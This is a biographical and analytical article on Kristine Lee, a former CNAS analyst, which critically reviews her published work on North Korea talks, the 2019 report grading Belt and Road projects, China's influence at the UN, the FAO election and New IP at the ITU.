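# Kristine Lee: her career and her published work on China, the United Nations and South Korea

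## Education, posts and co-authors

Kristine Lee was an analyst of Asian security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, from about 2018 to about the turn of 2021. There she co-wrote reports on China's infrastructure lending, its influence in the United Nations and its place in South Korea's telecommunications. In June 2020 she testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress. Most of her work concerns how much political leverage China gains when it builds, finances or helps to run something that other countries depend on.

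Lee worked in the Asia-Pacific Security Program at CNAS, which publishes research and recommendations on US national security policy. *Grading China's Belt and Road* (2019), which Lee wrote with Kliman, Doshi and others, lists the program's three research priorities: US competition with China, American alliances and partnerships, and the threat from North Korea. Lee wrote on all three. CNAS now calls the program the Indo-Pacific Security Program.

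The terms Belt and Road and Digital Silk Road recur in Lee's publications. The Belt and Road is China's programme, launched in 2013, to finance and build infrastructure abroad, including railways, pipelines, highways and ports. Estimates of its size varied when Lee was writing about it. Kliman and colleagues cited some of roughly $1 trillion and others of about a third of that, which were lower because many of the promised projects might never go ahead. The Digital Silk Road is the part of the programme that covers telecommunications, data centres, surveillance systems and other digital infrastructure.

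A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets equipment from different makers work together, such as one company's phone and another company's network. Standards can favour whoever wrote them, since the writers' products already fit. Governments and companies negotiate standards at bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

### Harvard and Seoul

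Lee received her Bachelor of Arts from Harvard in May 2014. She studied History and Literature and earned a language citation in Mandarin, according to the biography attached to her talk *Balloon Diplomacy* (Lee, 2015). Her senior thesis was on the American civil rights movement. She was editor-in-chief of the Harvard International Review, a student-run international affairs magazine.

She then went to South Korea on a US government Fulbright fellowship and worked with the Institute for Peace and Unification Studies at Seoul National University. She studied how Seoul organisations that campaign on human rights in North Korea shape the South Korean public's engagement with the issue. She presented the work at a Fulbright forum on 20 March 2015.

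The talk's title refers to one of the campaigners' methods. Some campaigners, many of them defectors from the North, were sending giant balloons across the border loaded with political leaflets and Choco Pies, a popular South Korean snack. Others broadcast shortwave radio programmes into the North. Lee contrasted these efforts to make North Koreans visible as people with the South Korean news, which she said was still mostly about soldiers and missiles.

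Her method was mostly qualitative. She mapped the groups that had appeared in Seoul since the 1990s, interviewed programme officers and researchers, and then closely studied the pamphlets, newsletters and video clips of one well-established organisation, the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights. In the interviews, staff told her that they aimed their activities mainly at Seoul's expatriates. If so, the groups' influence on the South Korean public might be slight or only indirect, and a close reading of one group's literature could not settle which. The talk reported work in progress and included no measurement of public opinion.

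Lee then earned a Master in Public Policy from the Harvard Kennedy School, where she concentrated on international relations and security studies. Neither CNAS nor the commission gives the year, but she must have earned the degree between the Fulbright talk and January 2019, when a magazine byline credited her with both Harvard degrees.

### At CNAS

The earliest dated trace of Lee at CNAS is her byline on *It's Time for the U.S.-South Korea Alliance to Evolve*, an article of 12 January 2019 in The National Interest, which she signed as a research associate. She had probably arrived some months before. In February CNAS published *Negotiating With North Korea* (Cronin and Lee, 2019), a full report she had written with Patrick Cronin. They thanked "dozens of officials and scholars" for their help, which suggests that the report took more than six weeks.

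Lee, then, worked first on North Korea and the US alliance with South Korea, and later on China. *Kristine Lee*, an undated biography from the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, describes her as a specialist in US strategy in East Asia who focuses particularly on the Korean Peninsula.

In the January article, Lee argued that having almost no purpose beyond managing North Korea put the alliance between the United States and South Korea at serious risk. The problem had become more pressing in 2018, as the two Koreas reconciled rapidly and Washington and Seoul failed to agree in time on how to share the cost of their military alliance. She wanted the allies to work together on other things, and thought economic cooperation was the easier place to start because South Korea did not want to provoke China over security. President Moon Jae-in's government was already courting Southeast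 Asia under its New Southern Policy, and the United States could coordinate its own infrastructure investments there with Seoul's. She also wanted Washington to mediate between South Korea and Japan, which were then arguing over whether a South Korean warship had locked its radar onto a Japanese aircraft.

Seoul's reluctance to provoke China gets only a passing mention in the article. It became central to her later work on South Korean telecommunications.

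The February report is more detailed. Cronin and Lee started with the final outcomes that North Korea, South Korea, China and the United States each wanted, then worked back to what the next two years of talks could realistically produce. They concluded that the talks could achieve something between arms control and arms reduction, well short of the full disarmament that Washington was officially seeking.

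If talks with North Korea made a breakthrough, they wanted it to halt production of weapons-grade material and provide at least a partial declaration of its weapons, which they assumed would be incomplete. Money from sanctions relief might be held in escrow until North Korea had taken substantial steps to disarm. A political declaration towards replacing the 1953 armistice should wait until Pyongyang had accepted a firm timetable. They also advised the United States to prepare for the talks to fail by deciding in advance when it would walk away and being ready to restart large military exercises with South Korea.

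Cronin and Lee recommended that the United States accept a partial deal, provided that it went further than ending the production of weapons material at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. Within weeks, at the end of February, Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Hanoi and parted without an agreement over nearly the same issue. Kim offered Yongbyon in return for the lifting of major sanctions, and Trump wanted more. The report had identified the central issue in the negotiation, but Kim evidently would not accept the deal it recommended.

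As a forecast it is less impressive. Cronin and Lee called the process "likely to be binary", with the talks either making enough progress to continue or collapsing, but they also allowed for a long stalemate and for "some in-between dynamic equilibrium". Very little could have happened that would have proved them wrong. (The MacArthur Foundation paid for the report. CNAS also had continuing support from the Korea Foundation, a South Korean public body.)

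Lee was more definite after the summit. In *The Hanoi Summit*, a CNAS commentary of 12 March 2019, she expected North Korea to turn away from its conciliatory approach to the United States. It did so, resuming short-range missile tests that May and blowing up the joint liaison office at Kaesong in June 2020. Cronin and Lee had listed the office among the achievements of the reconciliation.

She was still a research associate in April 2019, when the Belt and Road report appeared. Two months later, at its annual conference, CNAS gave her and Cole Stevens the 1LT Andrew J. Bacevich Jr. Award, which recognises emerging leaders who show courage, integrity and commitment to public service. The award commemorates an Army lieutenant who died of wounds suffered on patrol in Iraq (CNAS, *Presentation of the 1LT Andrew J. Bacevich Jr. Award*, 2019). Because CNAS employed her, the award is better evidence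 of her standing there than of her reputation elsewhere.

By June 2020 she was an associate fellow, according to the biography for her testimony, USCC's *Kristine Lee*, so she was promoted in the fourteen months after the Belt and Road report. The testimony was her first appearance before the commission. By then her public profile extended well beyond Korea. She had written for Foreign Affairs online, Politico Magazine, Foreign Policy and other outlets, and had commented for The New York Times, the BBC and CNN.

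The same biography credits her with four recent "popular pieces" on China's involvement in the UN. This slightly overstates how much she had written, because the links lead to one commentary, one podcast and two items that CNAS files as press coverage. The list also reflects how much journalists were consulting her in the first months of the pandemic.

The date she left CNAS is less clear. Her latest known CNAS publication is from January 2021, and CNAS's profile, *Kristine Lee*, now lists her as a former associate fellow. No known later post can be linked to the same Kristine Lee.

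### The people she wrote with

Lee wrote nearly all of her longer work with co-authors, and her place in the order of names changed. She was the third of four authors on the Belt and Road report, and the most junior. The first author, Daniel Kliman, was a senior fellow and the acting director of her programme, and had earlier been senior advisor for Asia integration at the US Department of Defense. Cronin led the programme before Kliman and later became Asia-Pacific Security Chair at the Hudson Institute.

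The other two authors worked mainly outside CNAS. Rush Doshi studied Chinese grand strategy on a postdoctoral fellowship run jointly by the Brookings Institution and Yale Law School, and was an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. Zack Cooper studied US defence strategy in Asia as a research fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, and had worked at the Department of Defense and the National Security Council. Between them, Kliman and colleagues had a good deal of experience in the US government. They regarded China as a strategic rival and wrote for governments weighing Chinese offers.

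Lee wrote her report on China and the UN with Alexander Sullivan. He trained in Chinese history and, at Columbia University, researched Chinese economic and security policy towards Mongolia and Central Asia. CNAS's *Alexander Sullivan* lists him as an adjunct fellow and former associate fellow, without dates. He has since co-written CNAS reports on military AI in US-China competition and on Taiwan's place in international organisations.

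Lee's name comes first on both South Korea reports. She wrote them with Joshua Fitt and Coby Goldberg, and Martijn Rasser joined them for *Digital Entanglement*, the report on telecommunications. Fitt was junior to Lee. A CNAS report to which both contributed lists him as a research assistant in the Asia-Pacific Security Program and her as an associate fellow. He later wrote *Digital Allies*, a CNAS report on technology cooperation between the United States and South Korea, with Sullivan and Jacob Stokes. Rasser and Fitt were among the nine contributors to a later CNAS commentary on the US government's Indo-Pacific strategy.

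Besides the two reports, Goldberg and Lee wrote *Retooling Democratic Good Governance*. Lee and Kristen Cordell wrote *Harnessing Multilateralism for Digital Development*, a brief that extended Lee's work on the UN to digital policy. CNAS names Goldberg and Cordell in its list of Lee's publications but does not give their posts.

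## The 2019 report grading Belt and Road projects

Lee's published work turned to China in April 2019, the month Beijing hosted its second international forum on the Belt and Road. Kliman and colleagues assessed ten Chinese projects around the world using the same questions and found at least three problems with each. The four authors did not say who wrote which part of the report, so they are all responsible for its claims and mistakes.

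### The seven challenges and the ten projects

They called the problems "challenges" and decided on each by answering a few questions:

1. Lost sovereignty. Does China have long-term equity or a long lease, or will a Chinese company run the infrastructure over the long term?
2. Lack of transparency. How clear are the companies involved, the terms of the deal and the progress of the work?
3. Unsustainable debt. Has Chinese financing made a financial crisis more likely or repayment difficult? Are there major cost overruns or doubts about profit?
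4. Little local benefit. Do local people share fairly in the profits, use the infrastructure and learn skills from it, or do Chinese firms and workers do most of the work?
5. Geopolitical risk. Could the project compromise the country's telecommunications, limit its partnerships with other states or give China's military access?
6. Environmental harm. Did anyone study the likely impact and listen to local concerns? Will there be lasting damage?
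7. Corruption. Does the country rate "high" or worse on the TRACE Bribery Risk Matrix, a ranking of 200 countries? Does the main Chinese company have a record of corruption abroad, or has anyone alleged corruption in this project?

They gave no rule for combining the answers when these pointed in different directions.

The report leaves out Sri Lanka, Malaysia and the Maldives because the press had already covered their projects heavily. It covers less familiar projects across seven regions and five kinds of infrastructure: ports, power, railways, pipelines and digital systems. In the table, a question mark means "insufficient information".

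| Project | Sovereignty | Transparency | Debt | Local benefit | Geopolitics | Environment | Corruption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyaukpyu port, Myanmar | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 7 |
| Coca Codo Sinclair dam, Ecuador | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 6 |
| Coal plants, Pakistan | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 5 |
| Space complex, Argentina | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | 4 |
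| Facial recognition, Zimbabwe | yes | yes | ? | no | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| Gas pipeline, Tajikistan | ? | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | yes | 4 |
| Luganville wharf, Vanuatu | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? | no | 4 |
| Budapest-Belgrade railway, Hungary | ? | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no | 3 |
| Haifa port terminal, Israel | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Jakarta-Bandung railway, Indonesia | no | yes | yes | ? | no | yes | no | 3 |
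| Projects with the challenge | 6 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 43 of 70 |

Some of these projects look very bad under any grading method. Ecuador's dam cost $2.8 billion and was essentially inoperable, and earlier studies had warned of a volcano near the site. Ecuador was to send China roughly 80 percent of its oil exports for at least five years to repay loans, including the one for the dam. Myanmar's outgoing government negotiated a last-minute deal that would give a Chinese state conglomerate 70 percent of the port at Kyaukpyu and the right to operate it for 50 years. Haifa is a much milder case. A Shanghai company was to run a new terminal there for 25 years, and the main worry was that the US Navy's 6th Fleet regularly visits the port.

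### Zimbabwe's facial recognition system

In March 2018 Zimbabwe agreed with CloudWalk Technology, a Chinese start-up, to introduce facial recognition across the country. Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, would supply cameras for airports, transport hubs and perhaps city streets.

Kliman and colleagues found that the project raised a sovereignty problem. Although the terms were secret, they thought China would probably run the system for a while because Zimbabwe lacked the technical skills, and CloudWalk had asked for all the facial data to go to China. They also found a lack of transparency, since neither side had published the terms, nobody had voted on the agreement and ordinary Zimbabweans had no chance to refuse. They had too little information to judge the debt risk because CloudWalk would not disclose the finances, although Zimbabwe seemed to expect a discount in return for its citizens'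 data.

They judged that the project did not lack local benefit. It was "not yet known" how much local labour and expertise it would use, but the system would be linked to electronic payments, which might help the economy. They found a geopolitical risk because the system exposed citizens' personal data and could entrench authoritarian rule. They found no environmental harm. They marked corruption as a problem, mainly because Zimbabwe ranked 185th of 200 on bribery risk. They acknowledged that an artificial intelligence partnership offers fewer opportunities for corruption than construction does, and said the risk lay in the associated cameras, cables and data centres.

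That makes four marks, but two of them rest on the same fact, CloudWalk's request for the data. The most serious concern, that the government would use the system against its opponents, has no category of its own. It appears under geopolitical risk, but it doesn't answer any of the three questions there. Every mark has equal weight, so a system for tracking a whole population gets the same score as an oversized wharf in Vanuatu.

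The report's treatment of missing information is odder. It counted "insufficient information" as no challenge, so it marked Zimbabwe down for hiding the terms of the deal but not for debt, because the terms were hidden. Seven of the seventy marks were "insufficient information", and had all seven gone against China, the total would have been 50. The report marked other doubtful cases, such as local benefit in Zimbabwe, as a plain no. It also recorded no environmental challenge for the space complex in Argentina, even though it said there had "probably not" been an environmental study.

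The report's stated rule was also to leave out problems that looked likely but had not yet emerged, but some of its marks break that rule. Zimbabwe's marks for sovereignty and corruption rest partly on what would probably happen later, and Vanuatu's mark for geopolitical risk rests partly on a possible future Chinese military presence.

Zimbabwe and CloudWalk had signed a "strategic cooperation framework agreement", according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*. That sounds more like a statement of intent than a contract to build. Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking*, drawing on the citizen-media network Global Voices, reported that CloudWalk was still moving towards a database of registered voters' faces in 2022. It is unclear whether the company ever finished its national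 system.

Other suppliers were moving faster. The campaign group Privacy International cited reports from March 2020 that Huawei, China's largest telecommunications equipment maker, had allegedly received $20 million to start installing public surveillance cameras with facial recognition software from Hikvision. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) named the same two companies as leading the rollout in the main cities. The Zimbabwean news outlet CITE has since described cameras with facial recognition and number-plate readers in Harare, Bulawayo, Mutare and Victoria Falls. Gatsi (2026) reported in *Police roll out smart traffic system at 20 Harare spots* that by October 2026 the police were using AI cameras to catch traffic offenders at 20 places in Harare and planned to extend them to other cities.

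The political fear also has some support. Paradigm Initiative's *Smart Cities, Safe Citizens* (2024) describes how three opposition activists reported in 2020 that they had been abducted. The home affairs minister responded with a record of where they had been and when, and the state prosecuted them for lying. They were acquitted in 2023. The record may not have come from facial recognition, but the case shows that the government was willing to use surveillance data against its critics. Kliman and colleagues were therefore right about the direction Zimbabwe was taking, but they may have graded the wrong company's project.

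### How much the scores can bear

Some of the marks are inconsistent. The report marks Coca Codo for lost sovereignty because a Chinese state company held 89 percent of the joint venture that won the contract, although none of the sovereignty questions concerns who builds a project. On the same criterion, it gives the Hungarian project a verdict of insufficient information, even though Chinese railway companies held 85 percent of the venture preparing the tenders and managing the project. It marks the Tajikistan pipeline "no" for geopolitical risk, yet it says the fibre-optic cable planned with the pipeline would give China significant control over the country's telecommunications, which is the first item listed under that risk.

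The corruption column is the weakest. Its marks match TRACE's country ratings exactly, with a yes for all five countries rated "high" and a no for the other five. Kliman and colleagues cited an investigation into bribery on the project itself only for Ecuador, so the other four yes marks mostly describe the countries rather than the projects.

Kliman soon drew a general lesson from the scores. In CNAS's *Don't be Fooled by China's Belt and Road Rebrand* (2019), he wrote that poorer and less capable states typically had more challenges. The five countries with a high bribery risk do average 5.2 challenges, against 3.4 for the rest. Without the corruption column, however, the averages are 4.2 and 3.4, so more than half of the gap came from a country ranking made before the projects were assessed.

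A bigger limitation is the lack of a proper comparison. Kliman and colleagues applied their questions to just one project without Chinese money, a wharf at Port Vila, also in Vanuatu, which Japan, Australia and the Asian Development Bank had backed. It scored zero. It also cost about $10 million more than the original estimate of $76 million, an overrun of 13 percent, and passed on debt. The Jakarta-Bandung railway failed on debt partly because its cost had risen from $5.5 billion to $5.9 billion, or 7 percent. (There were other reasons, including delays and doubts about whether enough people would pay for tickets.)

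The comparison shows a difference in lending terms. Japan charged Vanuatu 0.55 percent over 40 years, while a Chinese loan of November 2018 carried 2 percent over 20. One project free of the seven challenges is also enough to support the remark that they are "not inherent" to infrastructure that foreign powers finance. But it can't show that Chinese projects are worse on average. That would require grading a batch of Japanese or World Bank dams and railways on the same questions and counting how many of the 43 marks they also received.

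The ten cases also don't represent the Belt and Road as a whole. *Belt and Road Reboot* (Parks, Malik and colleagues, 2023) drew on a dataset of 20,985 Chinese-financed development projects in 165 countries. The dataset covers more than the Belt and Road, but it gives an idea of how small a sample of ten is. The selection wasn't random, and some of the projects were already prominent. The US national security advisor had personally raised Haifa with Israel's prime minister, and Luganville had attracted more international scrutiny than any other Chinese project in Vanuatu. Projects that already have critics are easier to document and likely to score worse.

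The US State Department funded the research, as stated in the acknowledgments. Washington was then promoting its own alternatives to Chinese infrastructure, so the funder had an interest in the findings, which is a good reason to check the grades. However, some errors in the grades favor China and others count against it. Counting unknowns as passes helped China, which one would not expect from a report written to suit its funder.

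The scores matter less for the purpose Kliman and colleagues had in mind, which was to give governments, companies, journalists and civil society groups a checklist for judging the next Chinese offer. They made the checklist by rewriting the seven challenges as questions, such as whether the project is transparent and whether it is financially sustainable. A project that ticks all seven boxes deserves serious consideration, and one that leaves any box empty needs close scrutiny. Equal weighting does no harm here, since one empty box is enough to prompt that scrutiny. The checklist also handles secrecy better than the scoring does, because a ministry that can't find out what a loan will cost can't tick the box.

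### Hambantota

Kliman and colleagues cite Sri Lanka's Hambantota port throughout the report, although it is not one of the ten cases. They discuss it under sovereignty, debt and geopolitical risk, and compare the ports in Myanmar and Vanuatu with it. In their account, Sri Lanka could not meet $1.4 billion in payments and had no choice but to give China a 99-year lease on the port, an arrangement they call a "debt-for-equity deal".

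A debt-for-equity deal would mean that China cancelled loans in exchange for a share of the port. The report gives no terms that show this. It doesn't say which loans China cancelled, if any, or whether the $1.4 billion was owed to China or to other lenders. If Sri Lanka leased the port for cash and went on owing the loans, it was a country short of money selling an asset, and the story says much less about what happens to those who default on Chinese debt. The lease would still be a long loss of control over a strategic port. But it would not be a seizure of collateral, which is how the "debt trap" argument treats it. (The report quotes the head of DP World, itself a large port operator, making that argument about Chinese companies.)

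The Sri Lankan story influenced the grading of the Luganville wharf in Vanuatu, whose mark on debt was based partly on analysts' fear of a similar swap. Yet Kliman and colleagues reported in the transparency section of the same case study that Vanuatu had published the wharf agreement in June 2018 and that it contained no clause giving China control after a default. The terms of an earlier loan for the wharf were better grounds for concern, because they let the lender demand the full debt at once if Vanuatu missed a payment.

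### The turn to digital projects

Kliman and colleagues also predicted that the backlash would not fundamentally change China's approach and that the main adaptation would be a growing focus on digital infrastructure. They doubted that China could switch to smaller, less controversial projects, as Xi Jinping had promised in 2018, because so many huge ones were already under way.

The digital half of the report has held up well. In a later CNAS report, *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, Chilukuri and Scanlon (2025) found the Digital Silk Road "at once less visible and more ubiquitous than ever". Chinese companies and officials rarely used the official label because foreign suspicion had made it a liability, but the companies kept selling, and Huawei was operating in more than 170 countries. Chilukuri and Scanlon also interviewed people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, so their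 report adds new evidence to the 2019 argument, although it comes from the same think tank.

Surveillance in Africa, which the 2019 report singled out, has become a large business. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, found that 11 African countries had spent more than $2 billion on Chinese technology for recognising faces and tracking cars, including over $470 million by Nigeria, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). Nyabiage reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese banks increasingly lend the money. In Zimbabwe, one of the 11 countries, some government critics fear that the state uses facial recognition to target them, according to Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026).

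This does not mean that most Belt and Road money now goes to digital projects, and the forecast did not require that. Ecuador's dam alone cost $2.8 billion. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because the Digital Silk Road has no official plan or boundary and almost any Chinese technology sale abroad can count towards it. China also does not lead in every market where it competes. Chilukuri and Scanlon put the American share of the global cloud market at 70 percent, and said US and allied companies had built over 90 percent of the world's undersea cable infrastructure.

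The report was less accurate in doubting that China would shift to smaller projects. By 2025 Beijing had cut back on giant state-backed construction in favour of what it called a "small yet smart" approach, which used technology as a cheap way to keep offering development support. Chilukuri and Scanlon attribute the change to China's weaker economy and tighter budgets. In 2019 Kliman and colleagues had based their doubt on Xi's prestige and the size of the existing projects, and had not allowed for China having less money to spend.

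## China's influence in the United Nations

In May 2019, CNAS published *People's Republic of the United Nations*, a study by Lee and Alexander Sullivan of China's behaviour at the UN. China had traditionally acted defensively there, isolating Taiwan and preventing criticism of its rule in Tibet and Xinjiang, the western region where it has detained large numbers of Uighurs. Lee and Sullivan argued that China was now changing the organisation from within, in ways that would also protect other authoritarian governments.

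They thought China wanted each government to interpret human rights according to local conditions, and to define democracy by "economic and social rights" instead of civil and political ones. In their view, it also wanted state sovereignty to be inviolable, so that outsiders could not judge how a government treated its people. It preferred to settle political disputes one to one, where its economic weight gave it the most leverage. It was also writing its slogans and programmes, above all the Belt and Road, into UN members' shared goals.

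"Redefining" is too strong a word for part of this, because economic and social rights have had their own UN covenant since 1966. China has ratified that covenant but not the one on civil and political rights, while the United States has done the reverse. Lee and Sullivan had a better case against ranking economic and social rights above civil and political ones, since a government can then use the roads and schools it builds to excuse jailing its critics.

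### Seven parts of the UN

The study covers seven UN bodies and functions: the Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA), the Human Rights Council, peacekeeping, the accreditation of non-governmental organisations, the ITU, the education and culture agency UNESCO, and the Office on Drugs and Crime. Lee and Sullivan left out the World Trade Organization, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and most of the Security Council's work because other scholars had already covered them.

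Later evidence supports some of these claims better than others, and it is strongest for DESA. Chinese nationals have long led the department, as the human rights group ISHR (2021) noted. In 2017 its head, Wu Hongbo, reportedly expelled a Uighur activist from a UN forum to which the man had been invited. Wu later told Chinese state television that "we have to strongly defend the motherland's interests". The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recounts the story in its report *Inside China's Strategy to Reshape the United Nations* (2026).

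The committee also lists 134 Chinese organisations with accreditation at the UN. The list includes groups that are not government fronts, such as Friends of the Earth in Hong Kong and New York University's Shanghai campus. The committee quotes a more useful figure from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which found that 59 of 106 accredited groups from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan had close ties to the Chinese government or the party.

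The evidence on peacekeeping is weaker. In a written answer to USCC, Lee said China had invested heavily in African peacekeeping because it had economic stakes in countries like South Sudan and Congo. The House committee makes much the same argument and says that China's peacekeepers go mainly to South Sudan and Abyei, a disputed area on South Sudan's border. But its chart for 2025 shows 472 in Lebanon, more than the 281 in Abyei, and only 13 in Congo. The economic explanation fits South Sudan well, since it has 871 Chinese peacekeepers and Chinese-run oilfields, but it doesn't fit Lebanon.

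On the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, Lee warned in 2020 about a cybercrime resolution that Russia and China had pushed through in November 2019. She said it gave authoritarian governments broad authority to censor dissent online, although it only started work on a treaty. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024, despite very similar objections from human rights groups.

### The numbers in the testimony

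Lee presented the argument to the USCC on 24 June 2020. Her written testimony, *The United Nations* (Lee, 2020), draws heavily on her report with Sullivan and adds figures on votes and money. Two months earlier, when Donald Trump halted US funding for the World Health Organization (WHO), she had argued in *It's Not Just the WHO* (Politico Magazine, 2020) that the agency's deference to China was only the visible part of a larger problem.

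Lee's first figure is that China agreed with the United States on only 5 percent of "important votes" in the General Assembly in 2018, compared with 6 percent for North Korea and 13 percent for Russia. Her footnote cites a Brookings paper published in September 2018, before the Assembly had held most of that year's votes, so either the year or the source must be wrong. The State Department chooses which votes are important, and it picks ones on which Washington lobbied hard. A low score therefore shows that the two countries disagree about what matters most to the United States, but it would take figures for several years to show that China's behaviour has changed.

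Lee also wrote that China had increased its contributions to the UN more than fivefold in a decade and had become the second-largest contributor "to the system overall". The growth was real, but China ranked second only in mandatory dues. In *Countering China's U.N. Influence*, Schaefer (2022) placed China fifth for 2020 when voluntary contributions were included. According to the House committee's figures, China gave a total of $2.48 billion in 2024 and the United States gave $14.26 billion.

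The dues are also poor evidence of a campaign, because a formula based on capacity to pay sets them. China's share of the regular budget rose from about 2 percent in 2006 to 20 percent in 2026 mainly because China got richer. (The American share is 22 percent.)

The letters on Xinjiang are better evidence of China's influence. In July 2019, 22 democracies wrote to the UN's human rights office urging China to end mass detentions there. China replied with a letter praising its record, signed by 37 governments, including some from Muslim-majority countries. According to Lee, Chinese diplomats had reportedly cancelled an event with Albania and threatened to deny Austria land for an embassy, but failed to stop either country from signing the critical letter.

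That majority held in October 2022, when the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a report in which the UN's human rights office had found possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. The United States had left the council in 2018 and did not sign the 2019 letter, which Lee thought notable. By 2022 it was back on the council and pushing for the debate, so its absence can't explain that year's defeat.

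In her written answer, printed in the USCC's *The Chinese View of Strategic Competition with the United States* (2020), Lee cited an estimate that African countries would get 86 percent more official aid on average if they voted with China an extra 10 percent of the time. She presented this as evidence about Belt and Road money, but the academic study she cited on the subject in her testimony used data from 2000 to 2013, nearly all from before the programme began. The link between votes and aid is also a correlation. China may reward votes, or it may lend to governments that already agree with it.

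### The election at the Food and Agriculture Organization

Lee's main example of vote-buying was the June 2019 election for head of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Qu Dongyu, a Chinese vice-minister of agriculture, won with 108 of 191 votes. The EU-backed French candidate received 71 and the US-backed Georgian candidate received 12, so their combined votes would not have beaten him.

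Lee wrote that Chinese officials had allegedly gone to Cameroon before the election and announced the cancellation of $78 million in debt, after which the Cameroonian candidate withdrew. She added that China had threatened to block exports from countries such as Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, and that all three reportedly backed Qu.

Lee's three footnotes for these claims all lead to one CNN story of 5 February 2019, more than four months before the vote, so it could not have reported how anyone voted. The ballot was also secret. China wrote off the debt, the Cameroonian candidate withdrew and Qu won easily. The claim that the debt relief caused the withdrawal remains an allegation, as do the trade threats. Lee's written testimony mostly uses words like "allegedly", but in her spoken statement she dropped them and called the election "rife with instances of coercion, inducements, and other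 corrupt practices".

The House committee also repeats an allegation that China pressed voters from developing countries to photograph their ballots. After UN inspectors began evaluating Qu's reforms at the FAO, he asked them to postpone the evaluation until 2024, well into his second term, and they agreed. CSIS's *Great Power Competition in the Multilateral System* says that under Chinese leadership the FAO has emphasised projects that fit the Belt and Road.

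### The ITU and New IP

The ITU's members write technical standards in study groups. A government or a member company submits a proposal, the group works on it, and if the members agree, the ITU publishes it as a recommendation. Recommendations are voluntary, but governments with few engineers of their own may adopt them unchanged.

Zhao Houlin, a former official in China's telecommunications ministry, was the ITU's secretary-general from 2015 to 2022. Lee told USCC that China was using its leadership of the ITU to advance Huawei as a "5G vendor of choice", but gave no source. Zhao did speak up for the company. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, called him a loud defender of Huawei, and Schaefer, Cheng and Kitchen (2020), in *Chinese Leadership Corrupts Another U.N. Organization*, accused him of breaching his duty of neutrality. His support may have helped Huawei's reputation, but the ITU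 doesn't buy networks, and 3GPP, a partnership of industry standards bodies, produced most of the detailed specifications for 5G.

In CNAS's *Harnessing Multilateralism for Digital Development* (January 2021), Lee and Kristen Cordell made the broader claim that China had used its leadership of the ITU to promote standards that favour Chinese companies and to legitimise its model of surveillance and censorship. The footnote cites a biography of Zhao, which is evidence of where he had worked but of little else.

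Better evidence was available. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, reported that China sent the largest delegations to ITU study groups and flooded them with proposals. USCC's *The China Model* (2020) argued that China's growing role in standards bodies was positioning it to corner emerging markets. But the size of a delegation measures effort. Showing that the standards favour Chinese firms would require knowing how many of the proposals the ITU accepted and who gained from them.

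The most ambitious proposal was "New IP", a new version of the internet protocol, the rules by which computers address data and pass it along. Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed it at the ITU in 2019. They said the existing protocol could not guarantee the speed and reliability that remote surgery or holographic calls would need. Lee and Cordell, citing the Financial Times, warned that New IP would make it easier for governments to monitor traffic and shut down websites. Other critics objected to taking the proposal to the ITU, where governments have the final say, instead of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of engineers that maintains the current protocols.

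The ITU never adopted New IP, which Western governments and the Task Force opposed. Its supporters later reintroduced parts of it under other names, and the dispute has continued at a lower level. In a September 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) accused Futurewei, a US-based research company with ties to Huawei, of placing Huawei-linked people in leading roles in standards bodies to promote proposals that would reshape the internet. Futurewei is a US-affiliated associate member of one ITU study group.

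New IP failed while Zhao, who is Chinese, was secretary-general. He evidently could not get a standard adopted when enough members opposed it, which makes the post look less powerful than Lee suggested.

Lee and Cordell wanted the United States to do more than fight over standards. They proposed a partnership between the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the ITU's development arm, which helps poorer countries build and run their networks. Nearly half the world's population had no broadband in 2019, and connecting everyone by 2030 would cost an estimated $428 billion. USAID already had a method for assessing a country's digital needs, used in Colombia and Kenya, and Lee and Cordell suggested starting with joint assessments. Shared programmes could follow, particularly in South and Southeast Asia.

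Having the ITU and USAID help governments plan their networks was a sensible idea, because a government that gets this help has less need to take a Chinese package. Lee and Cordell did not mention that an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, already ran the ITU's development arm.

They said little about artificial intelligence. They noted that the UN's Sustainable Development Goals provide no connectivity framework that covers it, and thought the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showed that it could set up monitoring for complex technologies.

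In September 2022 Bogdan-Martin beat Rashid Ismailov of Russia by 139 votes to 25 to become secretary-general of the ITU. She was the first American to win the post since 1965, according to Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022). Lee had told USCC that Washington should identify important UN elections early and line up votes for like-minded candidates, and this election had the kind of outcome she wanted. It was not a direct test against China, however, because China had no candidate and Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier.

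In July 2025, the Trump administration closed USAID, the American agency in the proposed partnership, and moved its remaining work to the State Department.

### Leaving or staying

Lee addressed most of her recommendations to Congress and arranged them in four groups:

1. Understand China's strategy. Hold more hearings, set up a centre in the US government to track what China does at the UN, and share the findings with allies and with undecided countries such as India and Indonesia.
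2. Raise awareness and build consensus. Introduce resolutions on civil rights, publicise the repression in Xinjiang and demand an independent UN investigation of it.
3. Deepen participation. Restore ties with the main agencies, help more Americans get UN jobs and train young diplomats at the US mission.
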